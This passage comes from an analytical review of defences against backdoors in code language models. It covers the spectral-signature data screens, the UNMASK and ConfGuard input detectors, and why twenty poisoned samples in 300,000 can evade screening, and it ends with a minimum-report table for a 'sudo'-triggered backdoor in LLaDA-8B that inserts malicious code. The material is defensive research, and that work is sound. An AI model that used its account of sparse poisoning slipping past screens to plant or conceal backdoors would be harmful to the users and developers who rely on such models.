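| 5% | −0.05 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| All 252 settings | 0.31 | 0.76 |

Recall does poorly overall partly because it does not account for the initial poisoning rate. In a dataset of 100,000 samples, a screen with 95% recall leaves 50 poisoned samples if the poisoning rate is 1%, but 500 if it is 10%. Either number may be enough for a working backdoor. The share of retained samples that are clean reflects this difference.

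That explains the gap across all 252 settings, but not the gaps at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. When the poisoning rate and the share of data discarded are fixed, catching more poison always makes the retained data cleaner, so the two measures must rank the settings identically. Using two discard shares, 10% and 15%, could reorder only settings with similar recall. The correlations at a 1% poisoning rate are nearly equal, as expected, but the large differences at higher rates don't follow from the definitions. Le and colleagues may have calculated the measures on different samples, so the 0.76 figure needs checking before anyone uses it to choose a defence.

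The protection figures are also imprecise. In the main comparison, every attack success rate for the fixed trigger is a multiple of 1/57, which suggests a test on about 57 functions. A measured rate of 16 in 57, or 28%, is consistent with a true rate from about 17% to 42%. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder, two configurations left the same share of clean samples, 99.9568%, but the attack success rate was 100% under one and 50% under the other. All the success rates in that test are multiples of one-eighth, so they may come from only eight samples.

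The correlation of 0.31 doesn't apply to a detector that checks inputs and refuses those it flags. Each detection blocks one request, so the attack success rate under defence can't exceed the share of triggered inputs that the detector misses. A data screen has no such limit, because the few poisoned samples it misses can affect how the model responds to every later triggered input.

The detection rate is a less reliable guide if the system rewrites flagged inputs, since it may replace the wrong part and leave the trigger active. A reviewer may also dismiss a correct alarm. If an attacker can try ten different prompts and the detector has a 99% chance of catching each, at least one gets through 10% of the time. At 80%, at least one gets through 89% of the time. In all these cases, researchers need to measure how often attacks succeed with the whole defence running.

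### Twenty poisoned samples in 300,000

Data screening can also fail because a backdoor needs so few poisoned examples. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained summarisation models on 10,000 Java functions. For eight of the nine combinations of model and trigger, the attack success rate rose from zero to above 80% as the poisoned functions increased from three to nine. Different teams developed UNMASK and ConfGuard.

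The spectral signature caught none of the poisoned samples in either of two datasets, one with 8 poisoned samples in 10,000 and the other with 20 in 300,000. Many of the backdoors worked well. On the larger dataset, the fixed trigger succeeded 83% of the time with CodeT5 and 61% with the related CodeT5+.

A simplified calculation suggests why the method fails. Suppose a trigger shifts a sample's representation by five standard deviations in one direction. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the trigger more than doubles the variance in that direction. At 1%, it adds 25%, and at 0.08%, only 2%. Ordinary differences between functions, such as their length, can easily cause more variation than that, so the method picks a direction that reflects those differences instead of the trigger.

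This would also explain why using more directions helps when few samples are poisoned. In Le and colleagues' tests at a 1% poisoning rate, attacks succeeded 98% of the time on average with one to three directions and 11% with ten or more. Wang, Yang and colleagues describe using only the top direction. They also discarded only 1.5 times as many samples as they had poisoned, which was 12 from the smaller dataset and 30 from the larger. Using more directions and discarding 10% of the data might have caught some of the poison, but it would also have discarded about 1,000 clean functions from the smaller dataset and 30,000 from the larger.

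The attacks also had favourable conditions, because the models updated their weights after every sample, which strengthened the backdoors. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the average attack success rate was above 80% with this setting but below 5% when each update used 32 samples. With 20 poisoned samples in the full training set of 454,451, no attack succeeded more than 14% of the time.

Checking inputs is more valuable if data screening misses this kind of attack, but there is little evidence that input detectors work on such lightly poisoned models. Wang and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 1% for UNMASK's rare-word backdoors. ConfGuard caught few attacks at the lowest poisoning rates its developers tried on CommonsenseQA.

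### A minimum report

Readers can calculate precision, F1 and expected cost for their own circumstances if a paper gives both sets of counts and explains how the researchers obtained them. They also need to know what happens to attacks and to ordinary users when the defence is running. The table lists the minimum, filled in for UNMASK on the LLaDA-8B backdoor that inserts malicious code when a prompt starts with "sudo":

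| Item | What Wang and colleagues report | What is missing or needs calculating |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs flagged | 100% of 100 at a 5% false-positive rate | No interval; the 95% interval is about 96–100% |
| Clean inputs flagged | 97% accuracy on new prompts, half of them clean | No count or interval; if UNMASK caught every trigger, the false-positive rate was 5–7% |
| Choice of threshold | Third-highest score of 50 clean prompts, averaged over 30 random splits | Nothing |
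| What counted as triggered | Every prompt with "sudo" added, whether or not the attack worked | Nothing |
| What counted as clean | The same prompts without the added "sudo" | A separate test on requests that use "sudo" innocently |
| Attack success under defence | 100% with no defence, 0% after repairing the model | No result for the detector alone; blocking every flagged prompt would give 0 of 100 |
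| Clean utility | 2.84 out of 5 before the repair, 2.76 after | No result for the detector alone; if it refused 6% of prompts and each refusal scored 1, the average would be about 2.73 |
| Assumed prevalence | None, though half the test prompts were triggered | At 1 in 10,000, about one alarm in 600 would be real |
| Delay | 0.95 seconds for prompts averaging 67 tokens | No measurement on prompts with thousands of tokens |

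The UNMASK paper is more thorough than most, and some of its gaps arise because Wang and colleagues treat detection as a step towards repairing the model. They measured attack success and answer quality after the repair, but a company might want to run the detector without retraining the model.

Filling several of these gaps would take little work. Wang and colleagues already have UNMASK's result for each prompt and a judge's assessment of each answer, so they could combine the two to calculate attack success and clean utility with the detector running.

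Testing innocent uses of "sudo", like those of "please", requires new prompts. "Sudo" is an everyday Linux command, but none of the clean coding instructions used to train the model contained it.
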